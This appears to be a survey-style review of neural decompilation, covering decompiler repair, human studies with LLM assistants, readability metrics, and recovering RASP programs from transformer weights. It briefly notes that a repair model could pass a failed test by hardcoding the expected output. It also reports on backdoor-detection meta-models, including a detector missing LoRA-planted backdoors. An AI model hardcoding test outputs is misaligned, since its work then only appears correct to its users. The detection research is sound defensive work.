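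Test-based feedback allows a different shortcut, since a model could pass any single failed test by adding a special case that returns the expected output, whether or not the binary contains such a branch. In one of AutoDecompiler's repairs, the first version mishandled an empty string. The failed test gave the expected output, `"None"`, and the model added a special case that returned it. Here the original function had the same special case.

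Other results count against the general objection. After Hu and colleagues' single repair, a language model that had not seen the feedback compared the code with the source and proposed inputs on which they might differ. Running these inputs confirmed errors in 11.3% of the programs repaired with test feedback alone and 6.3% of those repaired with both test and symbolic feedback, so adding symbolic feedback also improved the code by a separate measure. Decaf's search also brought the code slightly closer to the original source, although neither the byte comparison nor the reranker uses the source at run time.

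The risk depends on how easily wrong or unhelpful code can pass the check. Code that compiles to bytes identical to the original's is very unlikely to behave wrongly. A reranker can make mistakes, and more candidates give it more chances to do so, although Decaf's accuracy generally rose as the pool grew to 32. A short list of tests is the easiest check for wrong code to pass. Decaf chose its answers by comparing machine code and was graded by running tests, so its gain is more convincing than that of a system that gets its feedback and its grade from the same tests. AutoDecompiler appears to have been evaluated in this weaker way. Scoring its final code on freshly generated inputs, as Decompile-Diverge does, would show how much of its gain remains.

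## How human analysts fare with readable decompiler output

Testing how decompiled code behaves does not show whether people will understand it. Developers often present readability as the main advantage of neural decompilers, but few researchers have tested it on readers. In the two most detailed experiments, help from a language model improved novices' performance but did little for experts, and machine-generated names did not make people more accurate overall.

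### Analysts working with a language model

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, observed 48 reverse engineers, half of them self-described experts and half novices. Each participant worked on two programs, each with 26 functions and 400 to 500 lines. One imitates a server that accepts remote commands, and the other is an encrypted file manager. Participants had to explain how an attacker could read a secret file. They could study the pseudo-C in IDA Pro but could not run the programs.

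Participants could also use a language model on one of the two programs, chosen at random. They could ask it to summarise a function, rename functions and variables, recognise a known algorithm, explain a library function or look for vulnerabilities. They used models from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4o as the default. The experiment tested an assistant rather than a complete neural decompiler, but renaming and explaining pseudo-C are much of what a refinement system does.

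Two researchers graded each written explanation from 0 to 8, giving points for facts such as the name of the encryption algorithm, and divided the score by the time taken. Novices earned 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one, which the paper reports as a gain of 98% (*p* = 0.03). Experts gained almost nothing. Novices with a model did not differ detectably from experts, although groups of 24 are too small to show that the two were equal.

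Points per minute can rise because people understand more or because they finish sooner. The paper reports that experts averaged 4.79 and novices 3.12 without a model, but these scores equal the averages over all explanations, with and without a model. If the no-model figures are right, the models left both groups' scores unchanged and only made novices faster. If the figures are instead averages over both conditions, the change in scores is unknown.

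The benefit also depended on the code. Experts with a model were more than twice as fast as experts without one on four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but took more than three times as long on two custom functions. The models named 85% of the standard functions correctly, compared with 66% for people, but only 57% of the others, compared with 65% for people. Basque and colleagues call the difference on standard functions significant but print a *p*-value of 0.4, which would mean it was not.

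With a model, experts ended up with an average of 84 names, types and comments per program, compared with 54 without one. Novices averaged 67 with a model and 41 without. Participants who added more of these by hand understood the program better, but the number added by a model had no detectable relation to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about the code, and that automatic naming skips this step. It is also possible that people who already understand a program find more to name.

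Wrong suggestions did the clearest harm when participants asked the model to find vulnerabilities. Three participants each reported a nonexistent buffer overflow after a model suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned. Participants who asked the model for vulnerabilities more often also tended to score lower (correlation −0.35), though those who were already struggling may have asked more often.

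Mistakes in general were no more common with a model. Twenty of the 96 explanations contained a false statement about the program, ten from each condition. Newer models probably invent fewer vulnerabilities, and an analyst with a debugger could have tested the suggestions, so the harm may be smaller in current practice.

### When a plausible name is wrong

Basque and colleagues gave participants several kinds of help at once, while Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, isolated the effect of names and types. They showed 40 people, mostly students with reverse-engineering experience, four functions from open-source projects and asked two questions about each. For each function, participants randomly received either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with names and types from DIRTY, a model introduced in *Augmenting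 Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021).

DIRTY's variable names made no detectable difference to participants' accuracy or speed. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the odds of a correct answer could plausibly have been anywhere from 40% lower to 45% higher with DIRTY. Participants still clearly preferred its names.

One function, `postorder`, visits every node of a tree and calls a supplied function on each. Its three arguments are the tree, the function to call and some extra data to pass along. In simplified form, participants saw one of these:

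```c
/* Hex-Rays */
postorder(_QWORD *a1, __int64 (*a2)(__int64, _QWORD *), __int64 a3)
{
    v5 = a2(a3, a1);
}

/* Hex-Rays with names and types from DIRTY */
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
{
    ret = e(cmp, t);
}
```

DIRTY correctly inferred that the arguments included a tree and a function, but it gave the function's name and type to the extra data. Almost everyone who saw the plain version matched the arguments to their purposes correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got them wrong (*p* = 0.01).

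The call `e(cmp, t)` shows that `e` is the function. Participants who answered correctly said they looked at how the code used each argument, while those who answered incorrectly relied on the names. The code's logic was intact, so comparing its behaviour with the binary's would not have exposed the mistake. In Decompile-Diverge, by contrast, many of the diverging outputs with invented symbols also had faulty logic.

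The effects on the other functions were mixed. In one, DIRTY named a variable `ret` although the function never returns it, and participants with this version took about three and a half minutes longer to answer one question correctly. In a function that joins file paths, DIRTY's names `str` and `n` seem to have helped. In another, participants did better with DIRTY's types even though many said the types had hindered them. Asking people their opinion of the output is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they understood.

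### Measuring names against the original

Most researchers evaluate a recovered name by comparing it with the developer's. DIRTY's predecessor, described in *DIRE* (2019), reproduced the original variable name exactly in up to 74.3% of cases. Exact matching counts every synonym as an error. Edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace, gives partial credit for similar spelling, which may have little to do with meaning. Suppose the developer called a variable `size`:

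| Predicted name | Exact match | Edit distance | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `size` | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| `length` | No | 6 | Yes |
| `side` | No | 1 | No |

Embedding models, such as the one in SK2Decompile's naming reward, can score `length` as the better guess, but a name with a high score does not necessarily help a reader. Yang and colleagues compared seven measures of similarity to the original names, including ratings by 12 programmers, with participants' performance. On six measures, participants took longer to answer when the names were more similar to the originals. Only one measure had a significant positive relation to correct answers, and two had a negative one.

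These correlations do not show that accurate names slow people down. There were only four functions, so each measure had at most four different values to compare with performance. The functions with the most accurate names may also have been the hardest.

Types need a separate check because a type also determines where each field lies in memory. In one of the four functions, the source used a type called `array` and DIRTY predicted `array_t_0`. The names are close, but DIRTY's type had a field called `size` where the original had a pointer to the array's contents. This guess would score well in a comparison of type names, even though it misleads the reader about the data.

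For a program recovered from learned weights, there are no original names to compare with at all.

### Scoring readability without readers

Eom, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *R2I*, introduced a formula for comparing the readability of two or more decompilers' outputs for the same function. Their software parses each output and counts 31 features, such as `goto` jumps, type conversions, variables and lines. It ignores any feature on which all the outputs are equal. When fewer is better, an output with *d* more than the lowest count receives

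*e*^(−log₁₀(1 + *d*)).

If one decompiler produces no `goto` jumps and another produces nine, the first scores 1 and the second scores *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. For features such as recognised arrays, where more is better, the software subtracts the expression from 1, and *d* is now the excess over the lowest count. R2I is the weighted average of the feature scores and ranges from 0 to 1. The weights start out equal, but Eom and colleagues adjusted some after surveying 22 people. Most of those surveyed preferred `switch` to `if`, for example.

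Eom and colleagues report that R2I agrees well with readers' opinions, but the survey behind this comparison also supplied some of R2I's weights, so the comparison is not an independent test. According to *SK2Decompile*, the original R2I software often fails to parse code with user-defined types and functions, which skews results towards simpler programs.

An R2I score does not depend on what names mean or whether the code is correct. Swapping the names of two arguments or writing `!=` instead of `==` in the socket function leaves all 31 counts unchanged. A decompiler could also improve its score by leaving out a difficult part of the program, since shorter code with fewer variables and conditions scores better.

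Language models can score both the names and the structure of decompiled code. *ReF Decompile* (2025) describes a widely used method in which GPT-4o compares the decompiled code with the source and gives a score from 1 to 5. The score covers variables, loops, conditions and overall structure, so it measures resemblance to the source as much as readability.

Asjad used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge without telling it which code came from Ghidra and which from a language model. Ghidra's output averaged 1.46 out of 5, and the language model's refined code averaged 4.89. The refined code still scored close to 5 when the model had worked from pseudo-C that Asjad had scrambled, so a high score did not show that the input was intact.

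### Ugly but right, clean but wrong

A single readability score cannot separate awkward code from incorrect code. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, provide a way to do so. They compared decompiled functions with their source and asked of each difference whether it changed what the code did. If it did, they recorded a correctness issue. If it did not, they asked whether programmers commonly write code that way, and recorded a readability issue if they do not. This produced 15 broad categories and 52 labels in all. Some examples, slightly simplified:

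| Source | Decompiled code | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| `current->next` | `*((_QWORD *)(v5 + 8))` | Readability: pointer arithmetic hides a field |
| `bar(foo())` | `v1 = foo(); bar(v1);` | Readability: an unnecessary variable |
| `"}\n"` | `2685` | Readability: a number stands for text |
| A string | `0` | Correctness: the text is lost |

A patient reader can recover the text from 2685, which looks meaningless but contains the codes of both characters (125 + 256 × 10). The `0` is tidier but gives no sign that a string is missing.

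Two decompilers can also produce similar amounts of clutter but very different numbers of errors. In 25 functions, Dramko and colleagues found unnecessary variables 16 times each in the output of Ghidra and angr, an open-source decompiler. But they found 2 expressions with the wrong meaning in Ghidra's output and 52 in angr's.

The taxonomy also helps show which problems a language model can reasonably fix. A fixed rule solves a few of them, and solves others, such as hidden fields, once the types are known. A rule of thumb can remove many unnecessary variables by replacing each variable that the code sets once and reads once with the expression assigned to it. In a large collection of decompiled functions, 85.9% of these single-use variables had no counterpart in the source.

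A trained model helps most with names and the programmer's own labels for constants, which have to be guessed. Missing code and wrong expressions are much harder to fix because the pseudo-C no longer contains the necessary information. Dramko and colleagues do not expect a predictive model to repair these errors reliably. If a refinement model only makes such code easier to read, the code will still be wrong.

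Classifying problems this way normally requires the original source code. *FidelityGPT* (2025) adapts the taxonomy into six types of distortion that a language model can look for in the decompiled code alone.

### Changes that help readers

There is good evidence that cleaning up decompiled code can help analysts when it preserves the code's behaviour. Asjad cites a 2016 user study by Yakdan and colleagues in which participants solved three times as many tasks after changes designed to make the code more readable. Yakdan and colleagues' decompiler used rules, such as duplicating some code to avoid `goto` jumps. DeGPT, which checks its language model's edits, reduced a measure of mental effort by 24.4%, but Yang and colleagues note that its user study relied on preferences and subjective grading.

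In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) asked 113 people to read ordinary source code and work out what six mathematical functions did. Splitting a long expression into steps with meaningful variable names helped significantly only for the hardest function. When the variables had meaningless names, as they do in pseudo-C, splitting the expression seemed to reduce understanding slightly for two of the functions.

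## TraDe: a model trained to turn compiled transformers into RASP code

LLM4Decompile learned to decompile binaries by training on millions of pairs of source code and machine code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen applied the same method to network weights. They generated random RASP programs, compiled them into transformers with Tracr, and trained another transformer, TraDe, to recover each program from the weights. TraDe produced an equivalent program for 73% of its test networks. It is a small system, and all of its test networks had weights constructed by Tracr rather than learned in training.

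### Making half a million training pairs

Few RASP programs exist, so Thurnherr and Riesen wrote a generator. It repeatedly draws one of five operations and picks random inputs of the right type from a pool of variables, which at first holds only `tokens` and `indices`. Besides `select` and `aggregate`, the operations are `selector_width`, which counts the true entries in each row of a selector; `map`, which applies a function to every entry of a sequence; and `sequence_map`, which combines two sequences entry by entry. The generator draws each operation about as often as people use it in hand-written RASP programs.

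At first, each result joins the pool and nothing leaves it. Once the pool is large enough, the generator starts removing variables after using them, so the pool shrinks until only the program's output is left. Here is a made-up example:

| Line | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `tokens`, `indices` |
| `a = select(indices, indices, ==)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `a` |
| `b = selector_width(a)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `a`, `b` |
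| `c = aggregate(a, tokens)` | `indices`, `b`, `c` |
| `d = sequence_map(x + y, indices, b)` | `c`, `d` |
| `e = sequence_map(x + y, c, d)` | `e` |

For the input 3, 1, 2, this program returns 4, 3, 5. It takes five lines to add each token's position, plus 1, to the token. The variable `b` is always 1, and `c` is a copy of `tokens`. A random generator can easily produce code like this, which a programmer would not write.

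Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly and those with more than 15 lines. They also allowed at most two uses of `sequence_map`, because more could increase compile time from under a second to several minutes. Thurnherr also dropped the largest 10% of the networks, according to *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, his own account of the project. The filters removed most of the generated programs, and he worried that the rest might not cover enough of the possible programs. About 533,000 pairs remained, with programs of 5 to 12 lines and networks of 8 to 42 weight matrices.

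### Weights and programs as tokens

A disassembler turns a binary into text by listing its instructions in order. Weights have no such listing, so Thurnherr and Riesen made each matrix one token. They flattened the matrix into a list of numbers, padded the list with zeros to a standard length, and added a few entries giving the matrix's shape, layer, head and role. Other schemes they tried, such as one token per layer, did slightly worse.

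In TraDe's output, each line of RASP becomes four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs. An "empty" token fills any unused place, so the second line of the example is `selector_width`, `a`, empty, empty. Each token can take only 32 values, so TraDe cannot produce the invented symbols that spoil so much decompiled C. Its input contains no descriptive names, so the specification leakage in the Dart study could not occur.

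The model is an encoder-decoder transformer based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. The encoder processes all the matrices together, and the decoder writes the program one token at a time.

Training on more data roughly doubled the share of programs that the model reproduced exactly, from about 15% with 50,000 pairs to 30.6% with about 550,000, according to Thurnherr. In earlier trials on a simpler version of the task, removing wrongly compiled networks from the data raised that share from 34% to 40%.

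### Results in two modes

Thurnherr and Riesen tested TraDe in two ways on 1,000 new programs from the same generator. In the first, the model continued from the tokens it had already written, as it would have to with an unfamiliar network. In the second, they gave it the correct preceding tokens at every step, and it predicted only the next one.

| Share of test programs | Writing freely | Given the true prefix |
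|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 26% | 30% |
| Valid RASP code | 91% | 60% |
| Functionally equivalent | 73% | 41% |

Supplying the true prefix makes TraDe's code worse because many programs contain lines that could come in either order. Suppose the original starts with a `map` line followed by an unrelated `select` line, and TraDe begins with `select`. The evaluator then supplies the true first token, `map`, so TraDe goes on to predict the inputs of a `map`. The recorded line is a `select` with the inputs of a `map`, and it won't run. When TraDe continues from its own output instead, it finishes the `select` line and can put the `map` line next.

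The true-prefix figures for validity and equivalence therefore describe programs pieced together from separate predictions, which the model would never write by itself. The free-writing figures are the ones to compare with results for binaries.

The gap between 26% and 30% needs a different explanation. A model that always picks its most probable token gets the same programs entirely right in both modes, because its own prefix matches the true one until its first mistake. The difference could come from random sampling or different test programs for the two figures.

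Most of the inexact programs were close to the original. When given the correct preceding tokens, TraDe predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly in about 85% of the programs, and at least 68% in every program. But small error rates add up over a whole program. If each token is correct with probability *p* and the errors are independent, a program of *n* tokens is entirely correct with probability *p*ⁿ. A seven-line program has 28 tokens, so 99% accuracy per token would get about 75% of such programs entirely correct, and 95% accuracy would get only 24%.

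### Two programs, one set of weights

In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, the decompiled program differs from the original only in the function it applies to the result of a `selector_width`. One program uses `abs(x)`, which removes a minus sign, and the other uses `x if x > 0 else 0`, which turns negative numbers into zero.

| x | `abs(x)` | `x if x > 0 else 0` |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 |
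| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The functions differ only on negative numbers. A `selector_width` is a count and can't be negative, so the two programs always give the same output. A comparison of their code would still mark TraDe's answer as wrong.

No decompiler could do better here except by luck. Tracr's lookup table for a `map` covers only the values its input can take, so both programs should compile to the same weights, much as different C programs can compile to the same binary.

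### How much the 73% means

To see how varied their programs were, Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of them on 1,000 generated inputs and treated programs with identical outputs as the same function. They describe no separate method for checking TraDe's output, so the 73% probably also refers to matching outputs on a similar set of inputs. That is a far stricter check than the ten tests of a typical ExeBench function. Tracr also fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length in advance, which limits the number of possible inputs. With five possible tokens and at most five positions, for example, there are only 3,905, and an evaluator could test them all.

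The choice of test programs is a bigger weakness. About 60% of the sampled programs behaved the same as at least one other program in the data, although only about 5% had identical code. Some of the shared functions were trivial, such as returning "None" at every position. If a fifth of the test programs did that, a decompiler could score 20% by always writing such a program, regardless of the weights.

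Thurnherr at first suspected that some programs were equivalent without being identical because they computed trivial functions. When he checked, he found that TraDe also recovered more complex functions, but he does not say how many. The study has no control in which TraDe is given the weights of a different program, like the one Abualazm and colleagues ran with Dart binaries. Such a control would have shown how much of the score depends on the weights. The 26% of programs that TraDe reproduced exactly are better evidence that it used the weights, since exact duplicates are much rarer than programs that merely behave alike.

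The test also does not show how well TraDe would handle programs written for a purpose. *TracrBench* contains 121 RASP programs that people wrote or checked, along with their compiled weights. Researchers could use it to test this, at least for programs within TraDe's size limits.

### Obstacles to reading real networks

One of the three limits Thurnherr and Riesen name is that Tracr's weights are mostly zeros arranged in neat patterns, whereas training produces dense matrices with no visible order. Lindner and colleagues had already warned that Tracr models are unrealistic and that anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model with it.

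TraDe is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. Its published settings imply roughly 30 million weights, so those networks have tens of thousands. At the same ratio, a decompiler for a network with a billion weights would need a trillion. The ratio may not hold in general, since nobody has established how small a decompiler could be, but the study provides no evidence that it would shrink for larger networks.

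The last limit is that RASP programs are hard to read. A person may need several minutes to work out what even a 5 to 12 line program does. Thurnherr compares translating weights into RASP with translating a binary into assembly. Part of the difficulty comes from the training data. LLM4Decompile learned to write C the way programmers do, but TraDe learned to reproduce random programs, including detours like the one in the example above. The shortest program with the same behaviour would be a better training target.

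### Inverse Tracr: moving towards trained weights

The year before, Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, had built a similar decompiler and tried it on less artificial weights. Baker used three kinds of network:

- *Compiled* networks came straight from Tracr.
- *Compressed* networks kept Tracr's attention heads and MLPs but had a residual stream half as wide.
- *Natural* networks, as Baker called them, had the same narrower shape, but all their weights started out random and training set them.

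Compression works by training one extra matrix, *W*. If *r* is the narrow residual stream, each block reads *rW*, which restores the original width, and writes its result *y* back as *yW*ᵀ. Both steps are matrix multiplications, so Baker could merge *W* into the block's weights. For example, a query matrix W_Q becomes *W*W_Q. The network then has fewer weights, and variables that had separate places in the residual stream now overlap.

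Baker made natural networks by training them to imitate compiled ones. The training penalised differences in the final output and in the output of every attention layer and MLP, so the source program still described the steps of the computation.

| Network | Training pairs | Tokens correct | Programs over 50% correct | Programs over 70% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
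| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 95.4% | 58.4% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 87% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.2% | 88.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

Even on compiled networks, Baker's model reproduced far fewer programs than TraDe, despite having 774 million weights. Its programs were longer, with up to 15 operations, but the design probably mattered too. The model predicted every token in a single pass, so it could not adapt a line to its choices for earlier lines, much like TraDe when it received the true prefix. The scoring was also harsh, because if the model left out one line, all the later lines moved up and counted as wrong. Baker did not test whether the programs behaved correctly, so some of the 99.6% that were not identical to the originals may have been equivalent.

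The model had the most trouble with `map`. When two operations can run in parallel, Tracr combines their MLPs into one, and the model often failed to identify the combined MLP as two operations. In one case it predicted a single `map` where the program had four.

Predicting 60% of tokens correctly for networks trained from scratch, which Baker considered impressive, is weak evidence that the model could decode their weights, because many tokens are easy to guess. Baker's format gives every line five tokens and fills unused places with "NA", so one token in every `aggregate` line and two in every `selector_width` line are always filler. For the natural networks, 89% of the predicted programs were more than half correct, but only 8% were more than 70% correct. A model that had mainly learned which tokens are common could produce a similar pattern. Baker does not report a run with the wrong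 weights, which would have shown how high such a model can score.

The falling scores also reflect more than the effect of training. The models for compressed and natural networks had less data and were half the size or smaller. They overfitted, memorising their training examples instead of learning a general rule. Baker could not say how much of the drop on compressed networks came from overfitting.

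Producing more data would have taken a lot of computation, mostly for compression. Baker's 12-thread computer generated and compiled about 55 programs a second, so 150,000 compiled networks would take about 45 minutes. Compressing that many took some 20,000 hours of processor time. Researchers who train decompilers for C have no comparable problem, because a compiler produces the kind of binary they want to decompile.

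Thurnherr and Riesen also suggested compressed networks as a next step. Tracr's version of the program for reversing a sequence uses 45 dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that after compression, the network used the equivalent of about 12 separate features. A transformer trained from scratch on the same task also used about 12, but this does not show that the two networks compute the answer in the same way.

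Another option is to convert Tracr's networks into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes. This would make the training pairs more realistic, but somebody would still have written the algorithms in RASP.

### Reading learned weights without writing a program

Baker called the decompiler a *meta-model*, a model that takes another model's weights as input. Meta-models have done better on learned weights when the task was narrow. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and Baker (2023) trained one on about 4,000 image classifiers, some of which had a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network misbehave when it appears in an image. The meta-model detected backdoors with over 99% accuracy when the patterns were of the same kind as in training, and had some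 success with other kinds. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which classifiers had them.

In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) retrained part of an image network 60,000 times, each time to recognise one kind of object chosen at random from 1,000. He then trained a meta-model to identify the kind of object from the new weights. The correct answer was among the meta-model's top ten guesses 47% of the time.

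The meta-model was overfitting, partly because the same network can appear in many forms. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight matrices involved but not the network's behaviour. Atkinson added up to 400 rearranged copies of each network to the training data, which raised the top-ten score to 86%. Baker had wanted to do this for transformers but ran out of time.

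Atkinson also ran the kind of control that the RASP decompiler studies lacked. He moved neurons without moving their connections, which should destroy the network's behaviour but leaves the overall statistics of its weights much the same. The meta-model's accuracy fell, but it was still much better than chance after he scrambled one layer. It had apparently learned something about how the weights work together, while also relying on cruder clues. It did less well on a new type of network, trained to recognise two kinds of object. Both were among its top ten guesses only 8% of the time, though chance would be close to zero.

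Later systems have mostly predicted properties or written descriptions. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour prediction, model retrieval and model editing as the main uses of learned representations of weights. *W2T* (2026) works on LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that adapt a large model to a new task. It first converts equivalent adapters to one standard form, so it does not need rearranged copies, and then predicts properties such as the adapted model's accuracy. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe in plain English how fine-tuning had changed them, including hidden behaviours.

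A description of a network or a verdict on it is easier to obtain than a program, but it can miss a change in a part of the network that the reader does not examine. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model received a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a network's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored networks and none of 80 clean ones. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored networks fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only the attention layers, and an important table in the summary covered only the MLPs. When given a comparison of the networks' outputs instead, the same language model flagged 41 of the 48.

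Training a model to translate learned weights into code is harder, because there is no original program to serve as the right answer. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* notes that weights-to-code translation had worked only because the training networks were compiled from code. Other researchers have avoided the need for paired networks and programs. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a transformer with a specially designed architecture. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a general language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated a game-playing network with constructed weights into Python that matched the network in every game state.

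## D-RASP: extracting programs from trained transformers without a learned decompiler

TraDe and Inverse Tracr learned from pairs of programs and weights, which do not exist for networks trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by not training a decompiler. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats learned weights much as Ghidra treats machine code. It rewrites the whole transformer as a program by fixed rules, then simplifies the program while checking that it still gives the same answers as the network. It found short programs for 17 of the 28 tasks they tried. In all 17, the network also worked on inputs longer than its training inputs.

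### Rewriting the network as a program

The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that is closer to what a transformer computes. Its `select` operation returns a table of numerical scores instead of true-or-false values, and `aggregate` applies a softmax to them, as an attention head does. The `project` operation turns a variable into a score for each possible next token. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which have a 1 in the entry for the current token or position and 0 everywhere else.

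In a transformer like GPT-2, the vector at each position starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. If *t* and *p* are the matrices for `token` and `pos`, and *E* and *P* are the tables of vectors, then *x* = *tE* + *pP*. Substituting this into an attention head's scores, *x* W_QK *x*ᵀ, gives four terms:

*t*(*E* W_QK *E*ᵀ)*t*ᵀ + *t*(*E* W_QK *P*ᵀ)*p*ᵀ + *p*(*P* W_QK *E*ᵀ)*t*ᵀ + *p*(*P* W_QK *P*ᵀ)*p*ᵀ

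Each term becomes one `select` line. A reader can't interpret the entries of W_QK by themselves, but *E* W_QK *E*ᵀ has one row and one column for each vocabulary token, and each entry is the score for one token attending to another.

A transformer with one layer and one head becomes the 13-line program below, shown with descriptive names. The comments mark the parts that remain after simplification when the network's task is to find the most frequent letter.

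```
tt = select(q=token, k=token)
tp = select(q=token, k=pos)
pt = select(q=pos, k=token)
pp = select(q=pos, k=pos)
tokens_seen    = aggregate(tt + tp + pt + pp, token)   # kept, without the scores
positions_seen = aggregate(tt + tp + pt + pp, pos)
mlp  = element_wise_op(token, pos, tokens_seen, positions_seen)
out1 = project(token)
out2 = project(pos)
out3 = project(tokens_seen)                            # kept
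out4 = project(positions_seen)
out5 = project(mlp)
prediction = softmax(out1 + out2 + out3 + out4 + out5) # kept, with out3 only
```

Before each attention layer and MLP, the transformer applies *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the result no longer splits into separate terms for tokens and positions. To rewrite the transformer, Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation with almost no effect on the network's output. The step is then linear and can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. They prove that if the assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

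The program is exact but quickly becomes enormous. In a network with four heads per layer, every existing variable can pass through any of the four heads, which creates four new variables for each old one. Each of the resulting variables can then pass through the MLP, which doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer. A head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, so the number of lines grows about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues' formula gives these sizes:

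| Layers, with four heads each | Variables | Lines of D-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

### Pruning and simplifying

The next step removes everything the network can do without. The method gives each connection between two parts of the network a gate. When a gate closes, the receiving part gets a fixed vector instead of the sender's output. This vector is the same for every input and position, so it carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and the fixed vectors to minimise

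*D* + λ · (expected number of open gates),

where *D* measures how far the pruned network's next-token probabilities are from the original's. A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program that still agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs (its match accuracy).

The method prunes the program without ever writing out all 16 million lines. The first round removes whole connections between heads and MLPs, so closing one gate can delete thousands of lines. Later rounds remove individual paths through the network and then individual `select` terms.

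The remaining lines still contain matrices and MLPs from the network. The method tries to replace them with *primitives* from a small library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one place before the query". One primitive for MLPs turns the largest entry of a vector into 1 and the rest into 0. The method keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the network well enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations.

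If no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. For an MLP, the software displays sample inputs beside their outputs, and a person has to work out the rule. In a program for sorting numbers, this display showed that an unexplained MLP picks the largest entry of its input, or ends the sequence if no entry stands out.

These simplifications can reduce accuracy. Average match accuracy was 95% both before and after the primitives were added, but for one program, which takes three interleaved majority votes, it fell from 92% to 80%, below the threshold for a faithful program. The training that cleans up the matrices rewards correct answers to the task rather than agreement with the network. It stops if match accuracy drops too far, but it could still correct some of the network's mistakes, much as a neural decompiler can remove a bug that exists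 in the binary.

### Two extracted programs

Finding the most frequent letter takes three lines:

```
shares     = aggregate(token)     # equal attention to every position
out        = project(shares)
prediction = softmax(out)
```

Suppose the input is b, a, b, between a start marker (BOS) and a separator (SEP). At the separator, `shares` contains 2/5 for b and 1/5 for each of the other three tokens. The `project` line ignores the markers and uses the letters' shares as scores, so b scores highest. Huang and colleagues explain that no further calculation is needed because the letter with the largest share is the answer.

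Extraction produced this program from both a one-layer network and a four-layer network. The four-layer network's exact translation had 16,201,616 lines. After the primitives were inserted, the program matched the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and the four-layer network on 100%.

The other program copies a sequence in which no token occurs twice. In simplified form:

```
before     = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
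previous   = aggregate(before, token)
found      = select(q=token, k=previous, op=(k == q))  # SEP looks for BOS
following  = aggregate(found, token)
prediction = softmax(project(following) + bias)        # the bias favours EOS
```

The first two lines label every position with the token before it. The next two search for a position whose label equals the current token and fetch the token there. For the input BOS, 7, 3, 9, SEP, the network should produce 7, 3, 9 and an end marker (EOS):

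| Current token | Looks for a position labelled | Finds there | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | BOS | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | SEP | EOS |

If 7 occurred twice in the input, two positions would have the label 7, and `aggregate` would average the tokens there. The program therefore works only when the tokens are unique. Researchers had already found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models, and theorists had proposed that transformers use it to copy unique tokens. The method recovered this mechanism automatically, with a primitive for every operation.

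The final program copies correctly on 100% of test inputs but matches the network on only 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the network copied correctly on at least 99% of inputs in every length range.

### Which networks gave short programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and adding binary numbers, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the languages, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. The transformers had one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. Training inputs had at most 50 tokens. A network counted as generalising to longer inputs if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

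| | Networks that generalised | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

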